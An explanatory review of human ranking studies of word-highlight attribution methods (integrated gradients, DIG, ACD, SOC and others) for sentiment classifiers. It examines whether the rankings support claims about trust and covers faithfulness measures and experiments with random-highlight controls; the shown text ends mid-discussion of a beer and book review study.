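# Ranking studies of word-highlight explanations for sentiment predictions: what they show about trust and how to run them

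## Word highlights, rankings and the meaning of trust

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels a piece of text, such as a sentence from a film review, as positive or negative. Most are now neural networks, and a person cannot work out from their millions of parameters why a particular sentence got its label. Explanation methods are meant to help with this. For a given model and input, an explanation method gives each word an attribution score, a number for the word's contribution to the predicted label. Researchers usually show these scores as word highlights, which are coloured backgrounds that are more intense for larger scores.

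There are dozens of explanation methods, and they disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 that their orders were unrelated.) One way to choose a method is a ranking study, in which annotators order several highlighted versions of the same sentence from best to worst. Authors then tend to call the winning method more trustworthy, but whether a ranking can support that claim depends on what the scores measure and what "trust" means.

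### One sentence, two colourings

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) includes among its examples a sentence from a film review, "First good, then bothersome". The paper's classifier labeled it positive, though most readers would probably say that the reviewer ended up annoyed. The classifier was DistilBERT, a compact 2019 version of the language model BERT. It is old by present standards, but its apparent mistake is still a useful example.

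Suppose two explanation methods colour this sentence, with red for words that support the predicted label and blue for words that count against it. (Sanyal and Ren use the same two colours; the colourings here are invented.) Version A has a strong red on "good" and a pale blue on "bothersome". Version B has a strong red on "then" and a pale red on "good". An annotator sees both versions beside the predicted label, "positive", and decides which better explains that label. In Sanyal and Ren's study, annotators ranked three versions of each sentence, giving rank 1 to the one that "best justifies the prediction".

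A method's mean rank is the average of the positions it received across all sentences. With three methods and 50 sentences, a method that came first 30 times, second 10 times and third 10 times has a mean rank of (30 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 10 × 3) / 50 = 1.6. If annotators ordered the versions at random, every method would have a mean rank near 2.

### From words to scores

A neural classifier represents each token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) as a list of numbers called an embedding, so we can calculate how fast the probability of "positive" changes when the numbers for "good" change slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and it seems like a natural attribution score.

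Scoring an input by its gradient has a flaw, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a one-variable function. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 caused the entire change in output. Gradients can also be close to zero when a classifier gives its predicted label a probability near 1, even for words that led to the prediction.

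Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to collect gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the real input. For coordinate i of the input x, with baseline x′ and model output F, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

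Here α is the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral averages the gradient over the path, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the coordinate's change from baseline to input. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the integral. For text, they recommend an all-zero baseline embedding, while Sanyal and Ren use the embedding of the padding token, a filler that carries no meaning. Each word has hundreds of coordinates, so the last step is to add up their scores to get one score per word.

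Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the classifier gives "First good, then bothersome" a probability of 0.80 for positive and gives the baseline 0.50, the scores must total 0.30. Ignoring punctuation, they might be +0.45 for "good", −0.20 for "bothersome", +0.03 for "then" and +0.02 for "first". Those scores would produce something like version A.

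The choice of baseline can strongly affect integrated gradients scores. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each input gets a score of ½. From the baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second input changes between the baseline and the point. The model and its prediction are the same in both cases, and both sets of scores are correct. They answer different questions because each baseline represents a different idea of what it means for a feature to be missing, a point that *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on the choice of baseline, credits to Sturmfels and colleagues.

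GradientSHAP uses many baselines instead of one. It draws them at random from the data, takes the gradient at a random point on the line from each baseline to the input, and averages the results. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) calls this method expected gradients. The implementation in the Captum software library also adds random noise to the input before each draw.

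Sanyal and Ren's discretized integrated gradients (DIG) keeps one baseline but changes the path from it to the input, because points on the straight line between them can lie far from the embedding of any real word, where the model's gradients mean little. DIG's path goes through points close to real word embeddings, and each coordinate moves only towards its value in the input.

All three methods rely on gradients. Other methods delete or mask words and observe how the output changes, or fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, as LIME does. Sun (2026) lists these families in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and notes that researchers have recently adapted them to language models that generate text, so the technique is no longer limited to the small classifiers used in most ranking studies.

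### Plausible and faithful explanations

An annotator who prefers version A presumably does so because "good" is the sort of word that makes a review positive. That is a judgement about English, and it doesn't show whether the classifier used "good". Using definitions from earlier work, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They urge researchers to evaluate the two separately.

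Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. They reject comparison with human-marked words for the same reason, since people mark the words they think a model should use. In "First good, then bothersome", a person would likely mark "bothersome" as the decisive word, but a faithful explanation of the model's wrong label may well have to highlight other words.

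Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanations doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept predictions with highlighted words and reject those with highlighted punctuation. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its label. Sun treats whether an explanation helps a person reach a goal as a third quality, called utility, separate from the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the explanation convincing, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

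They also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so somebody can always find an input on which it misleads. A method needs to be faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

### Testing a highlight by removing words

A highlight amounts to a claim that some words mattered more than others, and one can test the claim without annotators. Delete the words with the highest scores and see what happens to the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, turned this idea into two measures. Write p(x) for the probability of the predicted label given the whole text x, and r for the top-scored words:

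$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone})$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, since removing the important words ought to hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, since those words alone ought to preserve it. Here are invented figures for the two colourings, with the single top-scored word as r:

| Version | Top word | p, whole sentence | p, word removed | Comprehensiveness | p, word alone | Sufficiency |
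|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| B | then | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

Version A scores better on both measures. Its sufficiency is negative because the classifier is more confident in "positive" given "good" alone than given the full sentence, which also contains "bothersome". If the figures in the two rows had been swapped, the annotators would have seen the same colours and would presumably have ranked them the same way.

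Both measures need a cut-off for what counts as top-scored. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, while Sanyal and Ren take the top 20%, which is two words in a sentence of ten. On ERASER's film reviews, which run to several hundred words, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. Sanyal and Ren's appendix gives the comprehensiveness formula with its two terms swapped. They almost certainly intended ERASER's order, since they also describe higher values as better and nearly all their reported values are positive.

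Sanyal and Ren add a log-odds score, which despite its name is calculated from probabilities rather than odds. They replace the top-scored words with padding, divide the predicted label's new probability by its original probability, and average the logarithm of this ratio. Lower values are better because they indicate a larger drop in probability.

These measures are also imperfect tests of faithfulness. Reviewers don't write phrases like "First, then bothersome", and Sundararajan and colleagues object to deletion tests in general because the output may fall simply because the input is unlike those the model was trained on. Deleting words one by one also works poorly when their effects depend on each other, as with "not" and "good". Still, unlike annotator rankings, these tests query the model.

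The classifiers in these studies are mostly trained on three collections of English film reviews. SST-2 has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing, each labelled positive or negative. Rotten Tomatoes has 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences. IMDB has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, with the same two labels.

### Trust, reliance and deserved trust

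"Trustworthy" already has several meanings in this literature. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that some authors use it as a synonym for "faithful", while Sanyal and Ren use it for explanations that annotators ranked well. Neither use refers to trust in the classifier, which is how most readers would understand the word.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) gives a more careful account. It starts from a definition of trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Trust therefore requires risk. A loan officer who uses a model's credit scores can trust the model, because the officer knows that a wrong score may lead to a default. By this standard, an annotator who ranks colour-highlighted film reviews for a fee has little occasion for trust, since nothing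 happens to the annotator if the classifier is wrong. A study in that setting can collect statements about trust, meaning how willing people say they are to believe or depend on the model.

Jacovi and Miller also argue that trust needs a contract, a statement of what the model is trusted to do. The usual contract is correctness, but they show that even this can be unclear. If a model is right only half the time, and an explanation reveals the kinds of input on which it tends to be right, a user can reasonably trust the model on those inputs even though its overall accuracy is unchanged. Likewise, if version A is faithful, it shows an attentive reader that the classifier gave too little weight to the turn after "then", which is a reason to trust this particular label less. An annotator could sensibly rank version A first and still come away with a lower opinion of the prediction.

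Reliance is what a person does with a prediction. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of trust studies, gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI system by accepting its predictions. People can say they trust a model and still overrule it, or follow it without much trust because they are short of time, so a questionnaire cannot replace a record of their decisions.

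Whether the trust is deserved depends on the model. Jacovi and Miller distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust, and trace warranted trust to the model's reasoning, when a user can observe it, and to its behaviour. A user may trust a model without being able to anticipate what it will do. If version A's strong red on "good" wrongly persuades a reader that the review is favourable, the highlight has raised both trust and reliance.

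## What the published ranking studies asked and found

In *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) asked eleven graduate students to rank explanations by how much each made them trust a model. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) repeated the protocol with a newer classifier. Sanyal and Ren (2021) ran a ranking study with a different question and 50 sentences per dataset. Each group was introducing its own explanation method, and in each study that method ranked highest.

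### Eleven students and four methods

Word scores cannot show that "not" reverses "very good", so Singh and colleagues wanted a method that scores phrases too. They built on contextual decomposition (CD), which splits a network's output score g(x) into two parts:

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

Here β is the part that comes from a chosen phrase and γ is everything else. The program carries this split through the network layer by layer, and the final β is the phrase's score. The new method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), first scores every word. It then tries adding a neighbouring word to the high-scoring groups, orders the candidates by how much the added word changes the score, and repeats until it has used the whole sentence. With "not very good", it joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase and then adds "not", which makes the phrase negative. The reader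 sees a stack of coloured rows, with single words at the bottom, phrases above them and the full sentence at the top.

All eleven students attended the authors' university and had taken a machine learning class. The sentiment classifier was an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sentence word by word and was common before BERT. It classified about 86% of film-review sentences correctly. For each prediction, the students saw four explanations: ACD, CD, integrated gradients and occlusion, which scores a word or phrase by how far blanking it out lowers the prediction. Each student ranked the explanations for three predictions from each of two image datasets and for three sentiment predictions, so the sentiment result rests on 33 rankings.

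Singh and colleagues used only sentences of 5 to 20 words that the classifier labeled correctly. They also chose sentences for which its prediction differed most from that of a deliberately damaged copy. They had made the copy for another part of the survey, in which students tried to pick the more accurate of two models. The sentences were therefore not typical of the dataset.

On the sentiment sentences, ACD had a better mean rank than each rival, with p-values below 0.005. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if annotators had no real preference, estimated here with a permutation test, which shuffles the method labels many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one. This is decent evidence that the students preferred ACD, but weak evidence that the preference would hold on other sentences, because there were only three. Even if ACD led a given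 rival on all three, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight. The small p-values presumably come from treating the rankings or the students, not the sentences, as the sample.

Before the ranking, the students read in the survey "Now, we show results only from the good model", and the question was which visualization "leads you to trust the model the most". They already knew that this was the better of two models, so they had a reason to trust it before they looked at any colours. Because they had to rank all four explanations, a student who found all of them worrying would still have ranked one first.

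### A display that gives the method away

The survey labelled the explanations with letters instead of the methods' names, but ACD's display has several rows, while a word-level explanation needs only one. A student could probably recognise ACD after one or two questions, and students at the same university may have known which method their colleagues were proposing. There is no evidence that anyone ranked ACD higher for this reason, but this design can't rule it out.

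The second problem is that the extra rows add information. The bottom row of an ACD display shows the CD scores of the single words. If the CD version showed only those words, participants were comparing one row of colours with the same row plus some phrases. They might then have preferred ACD because it showed phrases, which is useful to know when designing a display but does not show that ACD gives words better scores. Singh and colleagues are unclear on this point. They write that the hierarchy helped only on the harder of the two image datasets, but in the next sentence they report a significant lead over all the other methods, including CD, on sentiment.

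The rankings also differ in which end of the scale is best. The survey told students that 1 was the most trustworthy, but the chart of results treats higher values as better and gives ACD an average of about 3.5 out of 4 on that image dataset. Singh and colleagues almost certainly reversed the scale before plotting, which would make 3.5 a mean rank of 1.5 on the students' scale. They don't mention a reversal, but without one, 3.5 would put ACD close to last. Jin and colleagues also made 4 the best score, whereas Sanyal and Ren made 1 the best, so the published averages can't be compared without conversion.

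The restriction to correct predictions also shaped the question. Singh and colleagues demonstrate ACD partly with a sentence that the LSTM got wrong. ACD gave the right sentiment to a positive phrase about "a great ensemble cast" and to a negative phrase about a film that never rises above the ordinary, and the error appeared only when the two phrases were combined. This explanation is helpful, but it should make a sensible reader trust that prediction less, so it might well come last in a ranking by "how much they make you trust the model".

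### The same protocol on a shared display

Jin and colleagues had a mathematical objection to ACD. If we want to know what happens when two phrases combine, we first need each phrase's importance on its own, and ACD's score for a phrase depends on the other words in the sentence. Their alternative, sampling and occlusion (SOC), averages the surroundings out. For a phrase p, a language model proposes K different sets of neighbouring words c, and the program records how much the classifier's score s falls in each setting when padding replaces the phrase:

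$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(p, c_k) - s(\text{padding}, c_k)\big]$$

They sampled the 10 words around the phrase 20 times. A companion method, sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD), uses the same averaging within CD.

The human study followed Singh and colleagues in having people rank visualizations by how they would like to trust the model. The sentiment classifier was a BERT model with 92% accuracy on SST-2, and the four methods were SOC, SCD, ACD and GradientSHAP. This time the scores from all four methods appeared in the same diagram, a tree of grammatical phrases that comes with the dataset. That largely removes the display problem, since annotators could no longer identify a method by its number of rows. But ACD was shown without the hierarchy it normally builds, so the study compares ways of scoring phrases rather than complete explanations.

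SOC received a significantly better average than ACD (p < 0.05) and GradientSHAP (p < 0.001). Jin and colleagues report no significant difference between SOC and SCD. They also ran the study on TACRED, a dataset for finding relations such as "siblings" between people and organisations in a text. On TACRED, SCD beat both CD and a simple baseline that feeds only the phrase to the model (p < 10⁻⁶ for each).

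Jin and colleagues don't report how many people took part, how many sentences they ranked or which test produced the p-values. Their appendix gives the classifiers' settings and accuracy but nothing more about the human study. They followed an earlier protocol, which suggests a similar scale, but that protocol doesn't fix the number of annotators.

The p-values give stronger evidence for SOC's lead over GradientSHAP than for its lead over ACD, which suggests that annotators liked GradientSHAP least of the three. Jin and colleagues also compared each method's phrase scores with sentiment scores that people had given to the same phrases. GradientSHAP did much better than ACD on this test, with a correlation of 0.60 against 0.37. The two tests seem to rank these methods in opposite orders, although both concern how well an explanation fits human judgement. Annotators may have looked mainly at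 a few striking phrases, while the correlation covers every phrase in the tree, but this is a guess without the individual rankings.

### Fifty sentences per dataset

Sanyal and Ren compared discretized integrated gradients (DIG) with ordinary integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. They used a DistilBERT classifier trained on SST-2 and a BERT classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes, and took 50 sentences of 5 to 25 words from each dataset. Annotators saw each sentence with its predicted label and its words coloured by the size of their attribution scores, and gave rank 1 to the "most comprehensive explanation that best justifies the prediction".

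DIG had a better mean rank than integrated gradients on both datasets, with p below 0.001 on SST-2 and below 0.0001 on Rotten Tomatoes. Fifty sentences are a much better sample than three, and all three methods produce one score per word, so participants could not identify DIG from the format. In these respects, this study is the strongest of the three.

It is also hard to interpret because Sanyal and Ren don't report the number of annotators, who they were, how much they agreed, the order in which the versions appeared, or the statistical test used.

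The number of annotators affects what the p-value means. Suppose the test was a sign test, which only counts how often DIG ranked above integrated gradients. If one person ranked each of the 50 SST-2 sentences, DIG would have to lead on at least 37 of them (74%) to reach p below 0.001. If five people ranked every sentence and the test treated all 250 rankings as independent, DIG would have to lead in only 152 (61%). It's also unclear whether DIG's advantage was a mild preference that most annotators shared or a strong one among a few.

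Sanyal and Ren also report no test of DIG against GradientSHAP, although annotators ranked it alongside DIG and integrated gradients. On Rotten Tomatoes with BERT, GradientSHAP outperformed integrated gradients on all three of the paper's automatic measures. Its comprehensiveness, for instance, was 0.235, compared with 0.203 for integrated gradients. So for this half of the study, the reported p-value compares DIG with the weaker of the two older methods on the automatic measures.

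DIG also has two variants, which choose the words along the path differently, and Sanyal and Ren used the better one for each dataset. The choice hardly mattered on SST-2, where the variants' comprehensiveness scores were 0.310 and 0.307. On Rotten Tomatoes the scores were 0.267 and 0.237, and the lower one is about the same as GradientSHAP's.

Sanyal and Ren include examples that count against their own method, DIG. Their appendix shows ten SST-2 sentences coloured by DIG and by integrated gradients. They consider DIG's highlights more plausible in seven and those of integrated gradients more plausible in three, including "the issue of faith is not explored very deeply". They picked the sentences because they were interesting, so these counts don't estimate how often either method gives the more plausible highlights. They advise readers to treat such pictures as a sanity check and to rely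 on automatic measures and human studies to compare the methods.

One of the seven is "First good, then bothersome," where Sanyal and Ren prefer DIG because its highlights better match the predicted label. That label seems to be wrong, so the highlights they prefer make a mistake look reasonable. They don't say whether the model mislabeled any of the 50 sentences in the human study.

### From the question to the conclusion

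All three papers end with a claim about trust:

| Study | What annotators ranked by | What the authors concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | how much each visualization makes them trust the model | ACD enables users "to better trust a DNN's outputs" |
| Jin and colleagues | how they would like to trust the model | the new methods "enhance human trust of models" |
| Sanyal and Ren | which explanation is most comprehensive and best justifies the prediction | DIG "enhances human trust on model predictions" |

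Singh and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues, did ask about trust, but they obtained only a ranking. A ranking has no zero point, so it can't show whether all four explanations raised trust or all four lowered it. The claim that explanations "enhance" trust requires a comparison with people who saw no explanation. The project page of Jin and colleagues has the heading "Improving human trust of models", but the sentence below it reports only a higher "human evaluation score" than the competing methods.

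Sanyal and Ren's claim goes further beyond the evidence, because their question didn't mention trust. They first conclude from the mean ranks that DIG's explanations are "trustworthy according to humans", and their closing section extends this to greater trust in the model's predictions. But an annotator can rank a highlight first and still doubt the label. Their introduction makes the more modest claim that users found DIG's explanations "more plausible justifications of model behavior", which is close to what the annotators judged.

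Even that version depends on what annotators understood by "comprehensive". They were probably not thinking of the word-removal measure, and may well have taken the word to mean that the colours cover a good part of the sentence. Annotators who read it that way might favour whichever method coloured more words.

### Judges who could declare a tie

None of the three studies showed annotators random highlights, so we don't know how much better any of the methods would have ranked than colours with no connection to the model. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) did include them. Unlike in the other studies, its highlights covered whole sentences of long film reviews and came from two different classifiers. Both classifiers weight the sentences of a review before combining them into a prediction. One learned its weights from the review labels alone,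 while the other also learned from rationales, which are sentences that people had marked as supporting the label.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw two copies of a review with its predicted label. Each copy had one classifier's three top-weighted sentences highlighted, and the copies appeared in random order. The workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or answered "equal". Strout and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed a control question and required at least two of the remaining workers to agree. Three workers were enough for over 90% of the reviews, and a fourth broke the tie on the rest.

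The study used the 166 of 200 test reviews that both classifiers labelled correctly. Going by the published percentages, the workers preferred the classifier trained on rationales for 72 reviews and the other classifier for 34, and called 60 equal. The two classifiers chose the same three sentences in only about 1% of reviews, so identical highlights do not account for the 60 ties. In a forced ranking, the workers would have had to pick a classifier for each of these reviews, and the result would have looked more or less decisive depending on how they guessed.

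The sentences that the classifier without rationales weighted most beat three random sentences on 95 reviews, tied with them on 45 and lost on 26, so the random sentences did at least as well on 43% of the reviews. A film review has many sentences that make the reviewer's opinion clear, and a random choice will often include one. Similarly, a word-highlighting method could look acceptable on a short sentence where half the words are praise, even if its highlights didn't reflect the model at all.

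Strout and colleagues conclude only that training on human rationales improves explanations "as evaluated by human judges". This isn't very surprising, because a classifier that has learned which sentences people mark will tend to highlight sentences that people like. On reviews that both classifiers got wrong, the one trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. They consider the sample too small for a conclusion, but the pattern suggests that the explanations people prefer on correct predictions could be the more misleading ones when the model is wrong.

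### Letting people choose the units

A more recent comparison concerns which pieces of text should receive a score. In "the incredible view at the top made it worth it", the words "made it worth it" carry meaning together but very little individually. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool in which users group words into segments. An algorithm then estimates a score for each segment by removing different combinations of segments and measuring how a language model's answer changes.

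Ten participants used the tool to produce explanations for five kinds of task, including sentiment in Yelp reviews. Four other participants, who all work with AI, then compared these explanations with the output of two automatic methods. PartitionSHAP forms its own groups of words, and MExGen starts from large units such as paragraphs and divides only the highest-scoring ones further. For each input, the four chose the explanation that best informed them of the model's "decision logic and correctness". They picked the human-adjusted explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

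On Yelp reviews, the experts' choices split 67%, 33% and 0% among the three explanations. The published percentages are consistent with 36 choices in total, six of them on Yelp, so the sentiment result is probably four choices against two. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. The experts also chose only a favourite, so the results don't show which explanation they would have ranked second and which third.

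As with ACD, the experts may have been able to tell the source of an explanation from its format. Boyle and colleagues note that the automatic methods often cut text into pieces that make little sense to a reader, and an expert would notice such cuts before looking at any score. The experts may simply have preferred sensible phrases. That is still a useful finding for someone designing a display, and Boyle and colleagues claim little more than that people perceived the adjusted explanations as more useful.

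### What followed

Later work on DIG did not repeat its human study. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) changed how DIG picks its path and replaced the padding baseline with the embedding of the mask token, which stands for a hidden word. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, comprehensiveness was 0.389, against 0.301 for DIG in their own runs. Their other evidence is more automatic measures and their own reading of some coloured sentences. In two of the sentiment examples, they judge that integrated gradients found the right words and DIG missed them. They report no test of the new highlights with annotators in that paper, so it is unknown whether people would rank them above DIG's.

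Integrated gradients finished behind the authors' own method in two of the ranking studies but came first in a larger crowdsourced evaluation. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024), crowd workers evaluated seven methods and a random baseline on 100 texts from each of two datasets, IMDB film reviews and news articles. Integrated gradients had the best overall score on both, at 82.3 and 82.0. The same paper collects results from other ways of evaluating explanations, in which integrated gradients ranks anywhere from first to fifth. Whether a method wins a ranking study depends a good deal on which other methods are included and what the annotators have to do.

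Most evaluations of attribution methods involve no people, as Sarpong and Commey observe, and tests with experts on real tasks are even rarer. Recent papers on sentiment fit that description fairly well. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients gives clearer and more intuitive explanations than two alternatives, based on inspection of saved visualizations in which words such as "wonderful" and "engaging" had high scores.

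The closest 2026 study to a ranking study on sentiment is probably *The Overlooked Repetitive Lengthening Form in Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which covers stretched words and repeated punctuation. Three graduate students reviewed a sample of 200 texts. For the texts with lengthening, they saw word-importance results from five models in shuffled order and marked each result "agree" or "disagree", so they could reject all five, which a ranking doesn't allow. Because each result came from a different model, a low score could mean a bad explanation or a faithful explanation of a bad model.

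Other researchers have kept either the human rankings or the highlights from the older design, but not both. Sun has annotators rank explanations by overall quality, but the explanations are written sentences, and the annotators also score each one for coverage, redundancy and contradiction. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) tests highlights without asking people which they prefer. It uses controlled cases that distinguish whether a model took its answer from a supplied text or from memory, and a highlight method scores well if its top-ranked words reflect that difference.

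## Whether highlights raise trust compared with no highlights

A ranking compares explanation methods only with each other, so the rankings that ACD and DIG won don't show whether highlights raise or lower trust. Suppose people would rate their trust in a classifier's predictions at 3.0 out of 5 without highlights, and at 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4 with highlights from three different methods. Annotators would presumably rank the methods in the same order as they would if the ratings with highlights were 3.8, 3.6 and 3.4, even though highlights lower trust in the first case and raise it in the second.

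A study needs a group who see no highlights to tell these cases apart. A group who see random highlights also helps, since the mere presence of colours may make a classifier look as if it has reasons. If real highlights raise trust compared with the prediction alone, but no more than random ones do, the increase has nothing to do with which words the classifier used. Few experiments on text have included either group, and the main ones used tweets and customer reviews instead of film-review sentences.

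### Highlighted words in offensive tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, used both controls. Participants played a social media manager who had to find offensive tweets. They first labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled 15 tweets described as "very similar" while seeing a classifier's labels. The two sets were identical, so the researchers could see when someone changed an answer to match the classifier. At the end, participants completed a 19-item trust questionnaire.

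The study used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The third had the same design as the first but was trained on reversed labels. Each classifier's labels came with no highlights, highlights on the four words that most affected the label, or highlights on four random words. The real highlights were fairly faithful. Given only those four words, the 97% classifier produced the same label as for the full tweet 98% of the time, compared with 74% for four random words. After exclusions, there were 286 participants, about 32 for each of the nine combinations of classifier and highlighting.

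| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Stated trust | Switched to a correct label | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | none | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 97% | real | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 76% | real | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 3% | none | 2.0 | 33% | 9% |
| 3% | real | 1.9 | 17% | 7% |
| 3% | random | 2.0 | 25% | 7% |

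The last two columns show what share of the time participants switched from their own answer to the classifier's when they had the chance.

Highlights never raised stated trust. For the 97% classifier, average trust was 0.3 lower with either kind of highlight than with none. If the groups were about equal in size, that gap is between two and three standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive given the number of comparisons made. For the 76% classifier, real highlights made no difference and random ones lowered trust significantly. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that participants who had already seen several mistakes took nonsensical highlights as a further bad sign.

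With the 97% classifier, participants who saw no highlights reported the most trust but rarely followed its wrong predictions. Those who saw real highlights reported less trust but followed wrong predictions six times as often. Participants without highlights also accepted correct labels much more often than wrong ones (26% against 6%), a difference that disappeared with real highlights.

These figures are limited evidence because the 97% classifier made only about one error in 15 tweets, so each participant had roughly one chance to follow a wrong label. The gap between 36% and 6% reflects perhaps eleven people against two. There was no such gap for the 76% classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and say the measure needs validation.

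They also conclude that explanations cannot trick users into trusting a bad classifier. But their bad classifier was wrong about nearly every tweet, which anyone would notice. A classifier that is wrong a third of the time would be a harder and more realistic test.

### Real and random colours on hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The classifier was a linear model, which adds up one weight per word, so the highlights could show the real weights instead of an estimate. The ten words with the largest weights appeared in shades of blue, which didn't indicate whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake".

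On their own, the workers were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the classifier was right 87% of the time.

Lai and Tan use "trust" for the share of predictions that people followed, which is really a measure of reliance. Workers followed 78.7% of predictions with real highlights and 73.4% with random highlights (p < 0.001 for the difference). Both figures were higher than for workers who saw only the predicted label. Lai and Tan give the label-only figure in a chart, but we can put a limit on it from the accuracy they report. Write f_r and f_w for the shares of right and wrong predictions that workers followed. A worker gets a review right by following a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one, so

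$$\text{following} = 0.87 f_r + 0.13 f_w$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.87 f_r + 0.13 (1 - f_w)$$

With the label alone, accuracy was 61.9%. Lai and Tan also report that workers followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition. Workers who saw only the label must therefore have followed at most 66% of predictions. So random highlights, which had no connection to the classifier, raised reliance by at least 7 percentage points, more than half of the total increase. Real highlights added about 5 more points.

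With real highlights, accuracy was 72.5%, so by the same equations workers followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan found no significant difference between these two rates, although they did find one with random highlights. Each condition had only about 200 judgements of wrong predictions, so the study could have missed a modest ability to spot errors. Still, there is little sign that real highlights helped people decide when to reject a prediction.

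Another part of the experiment suggests that people respond to supporting detail without thinking much about what it means. Workers followed the classifier more when they saw a stated accuracy, even when it was 50%, which is no better than chance for a two-way choice. The effect mostly went away when they were also told that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

### Sentiment reviews that people can judge for themselves

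In the hotel experiment, a worker who followed every prediction would have been right 87% of the time, well above what any group achieved. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in nearly all the earlier studies reporting that explanations improved people's decisions, the model alone also did better than the person and the model together. One of these studies was *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a follow-up on the same hotel reviews that also highlighted the ten most important words. Bansal and colleagues list its accuracies as 54.6% for people alone, 86.3% for the model alone and 74.0% for the two together. When the model is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes people follow it more will look helpful.

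They therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Two were sentiment tasks, one with 50 beer reviews and the other with 50 book reviews. The classifier was RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, and it got 84% of the reviews in each set right. People working alone got 82% of the beer reviews right. Each condition had around 100 Mechanical Turk workers, who learned after every review whether they had been correct. They earned five cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they exceeded 90% accuracy or a dollar if they exceeded 95%, so nobody could earn the bonus just by copying the classifier. Unlike annotators in a ranking study, these workers earned less if they trusted the classifier when it was wrong.

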